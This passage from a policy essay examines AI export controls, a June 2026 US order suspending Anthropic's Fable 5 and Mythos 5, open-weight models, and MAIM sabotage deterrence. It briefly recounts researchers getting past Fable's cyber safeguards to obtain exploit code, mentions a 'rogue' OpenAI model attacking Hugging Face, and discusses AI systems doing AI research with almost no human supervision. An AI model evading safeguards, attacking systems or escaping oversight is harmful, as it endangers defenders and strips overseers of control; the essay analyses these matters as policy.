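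The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) reports that the bureau believed no existing model had reached this threshold. Published weights were exempt. So were the weights of closed models trained with less compute than the largest open-weight model, because a rival could download a comparable model. Alder, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would have needed a licence until someone published the weights of a model trained with 1.3 × 10²⁶. Companies from the 18 close partner countries could have used an exemption, but the bureau would have denied licences for most other recipients by default.

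Training compute is easy to define but a poor guide to what a model can do. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-5 would have been below the compute threshold and Grok 4 well above it, even though the two models scored within a few points of each other.

The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply with it, so the control on weights never took practical effect.

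### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable, the public version, had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for people who defend computer systems.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central passage, which required a licence to provide either model to any foreign country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The restriction covered employees on temporary visas, so some of Anthropic's researchers could no longer use the models they had helped build. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain what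 had prompted the order.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often sent such letters to stop chip exports to particular Chinese buyers. He cited a provision on emerging technologies and another on military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for using that concern to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

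Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. It could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers that night. Older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### The bypass and the dispute over it

The government's concern came from the work of researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, as relayed by Rozenshtein, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

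Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the government had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026) and denied that a phone call had prompted the order. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's job. He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said the law did not require it.

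Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow. As the company understood the evidence, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied to every company. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

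Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company also says that CAISI researchers tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the dispute and considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic had a stake in these results, and the government has not published an assessment to compare them with. Officials may also have worried more about what someone else might get with the same method than about what Amazon's researchers found. But if Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese hacker could have produced the demonstrated attack without Fable, which makes a worldwide ban hard to justify on the public evidence.

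The order also came during a political quarrel. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and some observers suspected that the administration was singling Anthropic out. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether rival models had the same abilities and whether his department had judged them by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

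### What changed before the lifting

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic but reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable remained unavailable to customers until 1 July, the day after the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls.

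By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often than the old one.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments also apply to future models, so the government gained much more from the dispute than the repair of one safeguard.

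### Customers and allies

The shutdown affected everyone who had built Fable into their products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for every internal tool that might call the models automatically, because a foreign contractor who used such a tool could unknowingly cause a deemed export. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The order was lifted a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

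Allied governments and companies lost a tool for finding security flaws in their own networks. They also waited longer for Mythos than American users, because the list of 26 June covered only US organisations. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners.

Some foreigners concluded that they could not depend on American models. Kohli (2026) made this case for India within two days of the order, in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*. In *The Anthropic episode*, the French law professor Christakis (2026) responds to such fears and rejects the idea that Washington deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe. Christakis's reading fits the facts better, since Americans lost access too. But a hospital or bank that needs a model every day has reason to keep a substitute ready whatever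 Washington's motives were. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives even when these are worse. The eighteen-day shutdown was probably too short for many customers to switch, but a second one would make the argument for switching much stronger.

### Nationality or vetting

Nationality is as crude a filter for customers as it is for employees. A ban on foreigners shuts out many honest users, and it misses American attackers as well as foreign ones using stolen American identities.

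Under a staged release, the laboratory first gives the model to users it has vetted, such as power companies and makers of widely used software, and widens access later. It chooses them by what they do and how well they protect their accounts, not by nationality, so a Japanese bank can qualify. The government moved towards this approach on 26 June, when it exempted the foreign staff of approved organisations. On the same day another developer, apparently OpenAI, announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

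A laboratory can also restrict particular functions and sell the rest of the model widely. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers gets the full cyber functions. Fable and Mythos were divided the same way in June. This approach works only if the public can't bypass the safeguards, and Anthropic and the government disagreed on that point. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model completely resistant to bypasses.

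Vetting has other weaknesses. A trusted partner can lose control of its access, as a contractor reportedly did with Mythos Preview. Large companies are also more likely than small ones to be on the list of approved users, and a government that approves the list can leave out firms or countries for political reasons. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that Washington still lacks both a standard process for judging security risks in models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds.

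### What the June order protected

The government justified the order mainly as protection against misuse, but for 18 days it blocked defensive uses of Fable as well as attacks. The government also cut off the Mythos partners for two weeks, which used up some of the head start that the American lead gives defenders.

The order added little protection against copying, since Anthropic already barred customers in China. If Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreigners, Chinese distillers could have kept using false identities, while honest users in Britain or India would have lost access. The complete shutdown did stop distillation of the two models, but only while they were offline and earning Anthropic no revenue.

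The order also did not protect the weights, which stayed on the same servers throughout. A permanent ban on foreign staff could even have shortened the American lead, because many of the field's leading researchers come from abroad.

The order did give the government leverage over other laboratories. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to show their frontier models to the government up to 30 days before release, but participation was voluntary. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow that procedure. If a laboratory waits the full 30 days, its customers lose about a quarter of a four-month lead. The laboratory can still use the model for its own research while it waits, and distillers have to wait too.

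## Open-weight models and the case for openness

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in one evening because the model ran only on servers the company or its partners controlled. Nobody can do that to a model whose weights are public. American laboratories mostly keep their best models closed, while several leading Chinese laboratories publish theirs. Many American companies now use these Chinese models.

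### What a published model contains

If the laboratory behind the imaginary Alder publishes the weights, a Chinese company can download a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations within hours. The company also learns the architecture, because nobody can run the weights without it. It can then run Alder on its own machines, study its inner workings and train it further. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the American maker of the programming tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in this way as the base for its own coding model.

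The company still can't repeat the original training run. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that laboratories that publish weights usually withhold their training data, data preparation methods and training code. Many Chinese laboratories also publish detailed technical reports, which disclose some of this information.

The user also needs enough chips to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is more than a server with eight H200s can hold in memory. A company can easily rent two such servers, but a hobbyist probably won't.

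Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that taking a model down from its developer's website would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, Anthropic could put a new classifier between the model and its users. The publisher of an open model can only release a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

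### Scrutiny, price and independence

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter asking lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Two dozen companies and groups signed it, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. They argued that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. Outsiders can test an open model as often as they like, on their own machines and without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

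Nobody can read a trillion weights the way a programmer reads source code. In November 2026, two House committees warned that ordinary security tests might miss problems in Chinese models. Uren calls this "a bit handwavy" because it could be true of any AI system. DoorDash, one of the companies the committees questioned, says it treats all output from Chinese models as untrusted.

Open models can also help defenders. In July Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, said it had used a Chinese open model to fight off an attack by a rogue OpenAI model. It might have used closed models instead, but those restrict cybersecurity work.

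Open weights lower prices because many cloud companies can offer the same model and must compete for customers. Published methods save other laboratories work. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a design that reduces the computing and memory a model needs. Z.ai adopted it instead of inventing something similar.

Supporters also hope that openness will prevent a few companies or governments from controlling the technology, because no supplier can withdraw a model from users who hold its weights. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that this makes open weights attractive even to governments that want control. A foreign bank running an open model would have kept its access during the Fable shutdown, though it would still have depended on others for chips and for the next model.

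### Safeguards that users can remove

A laboratory that runs a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, check requests with a classifier, keep logs and ban customers. Of these safeguards, only the refusals remain when someone downloads a model, and the user can train them away. Anthropic's Dario Amodei declined to sign Huang's letter and argues that sufficiently capable models could help people turn publicly available information into biological weapons. Both men have a commercial interest, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open ones.

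People are already misusing open models. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Some Chinese developers now try to limit what their models can do before publishing them. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Epoch AI still found in October that the model could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks. Weakening a model's hacking skills may also make it worse at finding and repairing flaws.

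The danger from any one release depends on what attackers could already get elsewhere. A model weaker than existing open ones adds little danger, but a new best open model gives its full abilities to people whom a closed service would have refused or banned, only months after closed models reached that level.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Much of this debate predates today's chatbots. In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom argued that "openness" covers several practices with different consequences.

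| What a developer shares | Consequences, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Probably faster progress, but a closer race when advanced AI is near |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare better, but the race may intensify |
| Safety techniques | Good, provided they reveal little else |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, because rivals have less to fear from each other |

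Bostrom worries most about the race to develop advanced AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. The leader then can't slow down without risking its lead. Bostrom imagines that making an advanced AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished. A developer less than six months ahead would lose its lead by doing that work. It could also lose its lead if a safe system runs more slowly than an unsafe one. With many competitors near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

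Bostrom weighs this against the lower chance, under openness, that a small group captures the benefits of AI. He is less convinced that many AI systems would keep each other in check, because developers who share code may build systems that have the same flaw and could fail together.

Parts of this analysis fit 2026 well. Six months is longer than the four-month American lead on Epoch's index but shorter than the eight-month lead CAISI measured. Computing power has become a major difference between the two countries. The worry about shared flaws is more concrete now that many companies build on the same few Chinese models.

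Other parts fit less well. Bostrom's list does not include weights, which give a rival a working system at once but not the knowledge to build the next one. The effect on a race also depends on who publishes. When DeepSeek publishes a model or a method, it helps Z.ai and small American companies catch up with DeepSeek, but OpenAI and Anthropic can read the same paper and use the idea with far more chips. Chinese openness therefore brings the followers closer together without directly shortening the American lead. It could shorten the lead indirectly if cheap Chinese models took so much revenue from American laboratories that they had to spend less on research.

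Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later, when the race becomes critical. OpenAI roughly followed this course. The drawback, Bostrom noted, is that a developer who can close at any time can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. The same doubt now applies to China's open models.

### Why Chinese companies publish, and who uses their models

ChinaTalk describes Chinese laboratories as fast followers that gave up revenue to gain trust, users and recognition abroad. They also have fewer chips to serve customers, and publishing their models lets other companies supply the chips. Some developers can earn the money back elsewhere because, as Bostrom had noted, a firm can profit from giving something away if that makes another of its products more valuable. For Alibaba that product is cloud computing, and for Nvidia, which publishes its own Nemotron models, it is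 chips.

In August 2026, 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to the House committees' report. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the platform's three most used models in October were all Chinese. These figures could understate the use of open models because they leave out companies that run them on their own servers, or overstate it because they leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch between models, so they probably pay more attention to price than most.

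Chan told Congress that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face by April 2026. Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama, once the standard open model. Downloads don't measure how much people use a model afterwards.

Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Qwen, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. The companies told the House committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, although the committees did not calculate what it costs a company to run an open model itself.

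American allies build national projects on Chinese models too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly funded by the government, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's Sea-Lion is based on Qwen. Beijing can't take these models back, so its leverage comes from deciding whether future models will be available.

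### Is Beijing closing the door?

In early July 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3. The next day Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports. Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open models, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Xi also called for "security and controllability" in the same speech, and that Chinese policy regularly demands both openness and control.

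On 16 October the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of export controls. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights and core methods of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train
- it has at least two trillion weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, which matches the one in the American Diffusion Rule. Four, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third could cover many more, because the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts and allows rankings by usage or training efficiency as well as performance.

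The draft rule leaves a wide exception for open models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that it would not cover technology that is already public, and that the government promises simpler procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences. According to ChinaTalk, laboratories have an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final. For now, companies must register exports of the listed technologies, though Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says which activities count is unsettled. Public comments were due by 15 November.

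The ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on infrastructure and government systems. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also want to stop core technologies from leaving the country. China has thus begun to worry, much as the United States does, about losing technology.

Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is showing it could stop the release of open models but hasn't yet done so. The companies' behaviour doesn't settle whether this is right. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights after the draft appeared, but it had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. An automatic licence would change little if officials did grant it automatically, but laboratories would still have to apply, and Beijing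 could later start refusing.

### Washington's support for open models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured open models. Chan cites the plan's argument that the shortage of strong American open models leaves China an important way to reach foreign users. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House exempted American open models from its new voluntary safety tests. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the exemption might end for models that become much more capable.

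This exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can withdraw the open model if a problem appears later. The exemption does little harm while American open models stay well behind the frontier, but the administration wants stronger ones.

The Trump administration's support for open models has so far consisted largely of statements and exemptions. The White House's August list of 15 critical technologies omitted open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). Industry lobbying has nevertheless had an effect. OpenAI backed Huang's letter after its publication, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vice-President Vance intervened on Huang's behalf when Nvidia's board considered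 reinstating him in November, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open models (The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*).

US policymakers are warier of Chinese open models. The administration has considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The chairmen of the two House committees want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models, and to give American developers of open models more computing power. Export controls can't keep Chinese models out or stop them from spreading. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

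Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain with the laboratories, which want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent safety tests. The models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, be safe enough to publish and pose no threat to the companies' secrets. The think tank admits that this leaves only a narrow range of models.

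The American lead narrows that range further. Suppose China's best model is open and trails the best American model by four months. If an American laboratory releases a six-month-old model, China gains almost nothing, but users who want the most capable open model will stay with the Chinese one. If the laboratory releases a two-month-old model, it wins those users, but the best model available in China is then two months behind instead of four. The gap returns to four months over the next two months unless the laboratory releases another model. An American open model can avoid this trade-off only by attracting users in another way, such as a lower price, a smaller size or greater trust.

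### The retreat from publishing methods

When Bostrom wrote his paper, researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Since then companies have become much more secretive. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the size, architecture, data and computing power, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Chan told Congress that American companies in general had pulled back from sharing their most advanced findings. Outsiders can't measure how far this has gone, because they don't see the papers that companies decide not to write.

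University researchers rarely have enough chips to repeat a frontier laboratory's experiments, and they can't examine the inside of a closed model. Since Chinese laboratories supply nearly all up-to-date open models, outsiders who need weights for safety research often have to use Chinese models. What they learn about a Chinese model such as Qwen may not apply to American models such as Claude or GPT.

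Bostrom argues that secrecy may harm safety research more than other research, because a developer soon notices if its model is less capable than it thought but may not notice if the model is less safe. Outsiders can correct such optimism, so he wants laboratories to share safety techniques even if they keep other methods secret. But safety techniques are hard to separate from other methods. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, which also turned out to be commercially valuable.

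### How long secrets last

A laboratory can keep a method secret only until someone else finds it. The time this takes varies enormously.

| Method | First known in secret | Published by others | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encryption scheme now called RSA | 1973, British signals intelligence | 1977, researchers at MIT | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way to break ciphers | 1974, IBM | About 1990, Israeli researchers | 16 years |
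| Training models to reason with reinforcement learning | By September 2024, OpenAI | January 2025, DeepSeek | At least 4 months |

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. The company said that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more time to think, but it hid the model's full reasoning and gave few details of the training. DeepSeek showed its own reasoning model ten weeks later, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1 with its weights and a description of the method. Moonshot described a similar approach at almost the same time. Grogan traces o1 and R1 to the same basic idea of letting a model use more computing power on each answer.

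DeepSeek may not have worked independently. OpenAI accuses it of distillation, and o1 had already shown that the approach worked. But in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, so it already had an important part of the method.

The two older secrets lasted longer partly because outsiders didn't know there was anything to find. To earn money from a discovery, an AI laboratory usually has to sell a product that shows what is possible. Methods that leave no trace in the product may stay secret longer. We can't tell how much longer from the known cases, because they don't include the best-kept secrets.

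The method behind OpenAI's o1 stayed secret for four months, which is as long as the whole American lead on Epoch's index. If OpenAI had published the method with o1, Chinese laboratories could have started copying it that day. Secrecy can therefore help preserve a lead of this size if the laboratory keeps finding new methods as fast as its rivals work out the old ones.

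## Sabotage, counter-theft and deterrence

Secrecy, security and export controls limit what a rival can take from American laboratories. A government can also spy on, steal from or damage the rival's own programme, or threaten to do so. China has the same options against the United States, and because American laboratories lead, they are the more obvious target.

### From espionage to air strikes

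| Option | What it could achieve | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Shows how close the rival is to AGI | Doesn't slow the rival |
| Theft of weights or methods | Brings the thief level with the rival | Gains fade unless the thief has the chips and engineers to build on them |
| Covert cyber sabotage | Spoils or delays a training run | The rival repairs the damage and tightens its security |
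| Physical attack | Destroys chips and buildings that take months or years to replace | Could start a war |
| Declared threat of punishment | May prevent a theft or an attack at little cost | Fails if the rival doesn't believe it |

The other options all depend on espionage, because a government that misjudges how close its rival is to AGI may attack a harmless project or ignore a dangerous one.

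Past sabotage of weapons programmes has had mixed results. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which compares ways states might handle advanced AI, cites three campaigns against nuclear programmes: the Allies' sabotage in Nazi Germany, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyber sabotage in North Korea. Germany never built a bomb, but it probably wasn't close to one. Iran lost about a thousand centrifuges to the Stuxnet cyberattack and replaced them. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and has built many since.

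Delaying a rival may matter more in AI because the American lead is so short. If an attack stopped all frontier progress in China for two months, a four-month American lead would grow to six months. A Chinese attack that did the same to American laboratories would cut the lead from four months to two.

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. No state is known to have struck a data centre in peacetime to stop an AI project.

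### How MAIM is supposed to work

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If all sides understood this, they reasoned, none would dare to seek it.

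Hendrycks and Khoja answer the plan's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They accept that a state with sole control of superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage. They add that its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the system peacefully, and would also have to fear that its makers might lose control of it.

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter "intelligence recursion", AI research that AI systems carry out entirely on their own. Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that the laboratory behind the imaginary Alder is about to have 10,000 copies of the model design its successor, with almost no human supervision. Beijing would first tell Washington what it knows and warn that it considers the project a threat to its survival. If the work continued, Chinese agencies would disrupt it covertly, then move to open cyberattacks, and physically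 strike the data centre only as a last resort. Washington could end the crisis at any point by stopping the project or letting inspectors verify that it was harmless.

Nuclear powers deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They conclude that MAIM can work even if the saboteur stays anonymous, because the risk of sabotage can itself deter a project.

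MAIM works only if each side can see the other's AI projects, damage them, and convince the other that it would. Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that rivals can damage frontier projects today. The data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years. China is well placed to interrupt that supply because American laboratories depend on chips made in Taiwan, across a strait from the Chinese mainland.

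Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This advice conflicts with the highest security levels for model weights, because isolating a network to prevent theft also protects it from sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence and cooperation over a race, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. American laboratories still need to protect their weights from theft, but doing so could make a crisis with China more dangerous.

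IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument for MAIM down into three claims. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, China will resort to sabotage. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Each claim assumes that the previous ones are true, so their probabilities multiply. If each is 70 per cent likely on that assumption, the whole chain holds with a probability of

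0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34 per cent.

A government could therefore find every step likely and still expect MAIM to fail.

### When sabotage pays

A simple formula shows what a government would have to weigh before it attacked. Let s be the chance that sabotage succeeds, p the chance that the rival otherwise reaches AGI, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage pays if

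s × p × L > C.

Suppose that p is 0.3, L is 100 and C is 10. If s is 0.5, the expected benefit is

0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15,

which is more than the cost. If s is 0.2, the benefit is only 6 and sabotage doesn't pay. The two sides of the formula are equal when s is 10 / 30, or about 0.33.

The threatened country can make sabotage unattractive by changing any of the four quantities.

| Change | s × p × L | C | Does sabotage pay? |
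|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0.5) | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Better security lowers s to 0.2 | 6 | 10 | No |
| Inspections convince the rival that p is 0.1 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Guarantees and stronger defences lower the rival's expected loss to 50 | 7.5 | 10 | No |
| A credible threat of retaliation raises C to 20 | 15 | 20 | No |

Spreading a project over several sites also lowers s. Suppose an attacker must disable every site and has an independent 80 per cent chance of disabling each one. With four sites, its chance of success is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and the expected benefit is 12.3. With five sites, the chance falls to 0.33 and the expected benefit to 9.8, just below the cost.

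The saboteur acts on its own estimates, which may be wrong. A rival that puts p above 0.5 would find even a project with strong security (s = 0.2) worth attacking. A chief executive who tells investors that AGI is a year away may therefore make an attack on the company's data centre more likely.

The formula treats success as final. If sabotage merely delays the rival and so prevents half the loss, the benefit at s = 0.5 drops to 7.5 and the attack no longer pays. The formula also compares sabotage only with doing nothing. Suppose that an inspection agreement would cost 2 and lower p from 0.3 to 0.2. It would bring a net gain of

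0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8,

compared with 15 − 10 = 5 for sabotage.

The costs (C) and losses (L) are even harder to estimate than the probabilities. If an attack carries a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear war, and the loss from such a war is set at 1,000, that risk adds 50 to C. L has no obvious upper limit. An official who thinks that Chinese AGI would mean permanent subjugation might set it at 1,000, and sabotage would then be worthwhile at a success rate of just over 3 per cent if C stayed at 10. The formula also leaves out the danger that the saboteur's own AI programme could go out of control after the rival's has stopped.

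### Red lines and what a rival can see

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states would behave as MAIM predicts. They argue that AI development has no clear red lines, and that rivals can see little of it and may be unable to retaliate. David Abecassis raises similar doubts in *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence.

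Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion, in which AI systems do AI research on their own, is a red line, and that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. But both sides would notice at once if an attack shut down the power grid. The start of recursion could be harder to identify, because laboratories hand over research to AI systems gradually, and even their own staff might disagree about when the systems were working entirely on their own.

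The speed of a recursion matters as much as its definition. Abecassis argues that it might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Suppose China's intelligence services need a month to confirm a report and its leaders need another month to agree on a response. Those two months are fast enough if the recursion takes a year, but far too slow if it takes three weeks. If the recursion were that fast, Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line earlier. An earlier line would leave more time to respond, but it would also cover more ordinary research and cause more false alarms.

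Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, focuses on what rivals can't see and points out that sudden advances could take a state by surprise. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A better training method may leave no visible trace.

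Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their plan would at least add inspections of data centres and checks on the location of chips. They may be right that MAIM is no worse than an unregulated race in this respect, but that doesn't show it would be stable before such inspections exist. Until then, when American laboratories tighten their security, Beijing also has less evidence that a project is harmless.

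### Dispersed chips and surviving knowledge

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could stop a rival's progress for long. If an attacker destroyed the data centre where Alder runs, the laboratory would lose its chips, but a backup of the weights could survive on a portable drive, and the researchers would still know their methods. They could continue more slowly on rented chips.

Hendrycks and Khoja base their argument on the size of frontier projects. A laboratory can keep its files in many places, but it can't easily hide or replace tens of thousands of connected chips. This is a good argument about large training runs, but a weaker one about the later stages of development. In those stages, many copies of a finished model write and test code, and that work can be spread over smaller sites.

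Chinese laboratories also rent chips in other countries. The United States would have to attack a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, with which it has no quarrel, to disable those chips by force. If the November 2026 rule on remote access pushes this computing back to China, the data centres may become easier to find, but any strike on them would be an attack on Chinese territory.

### Deterrence or escalation

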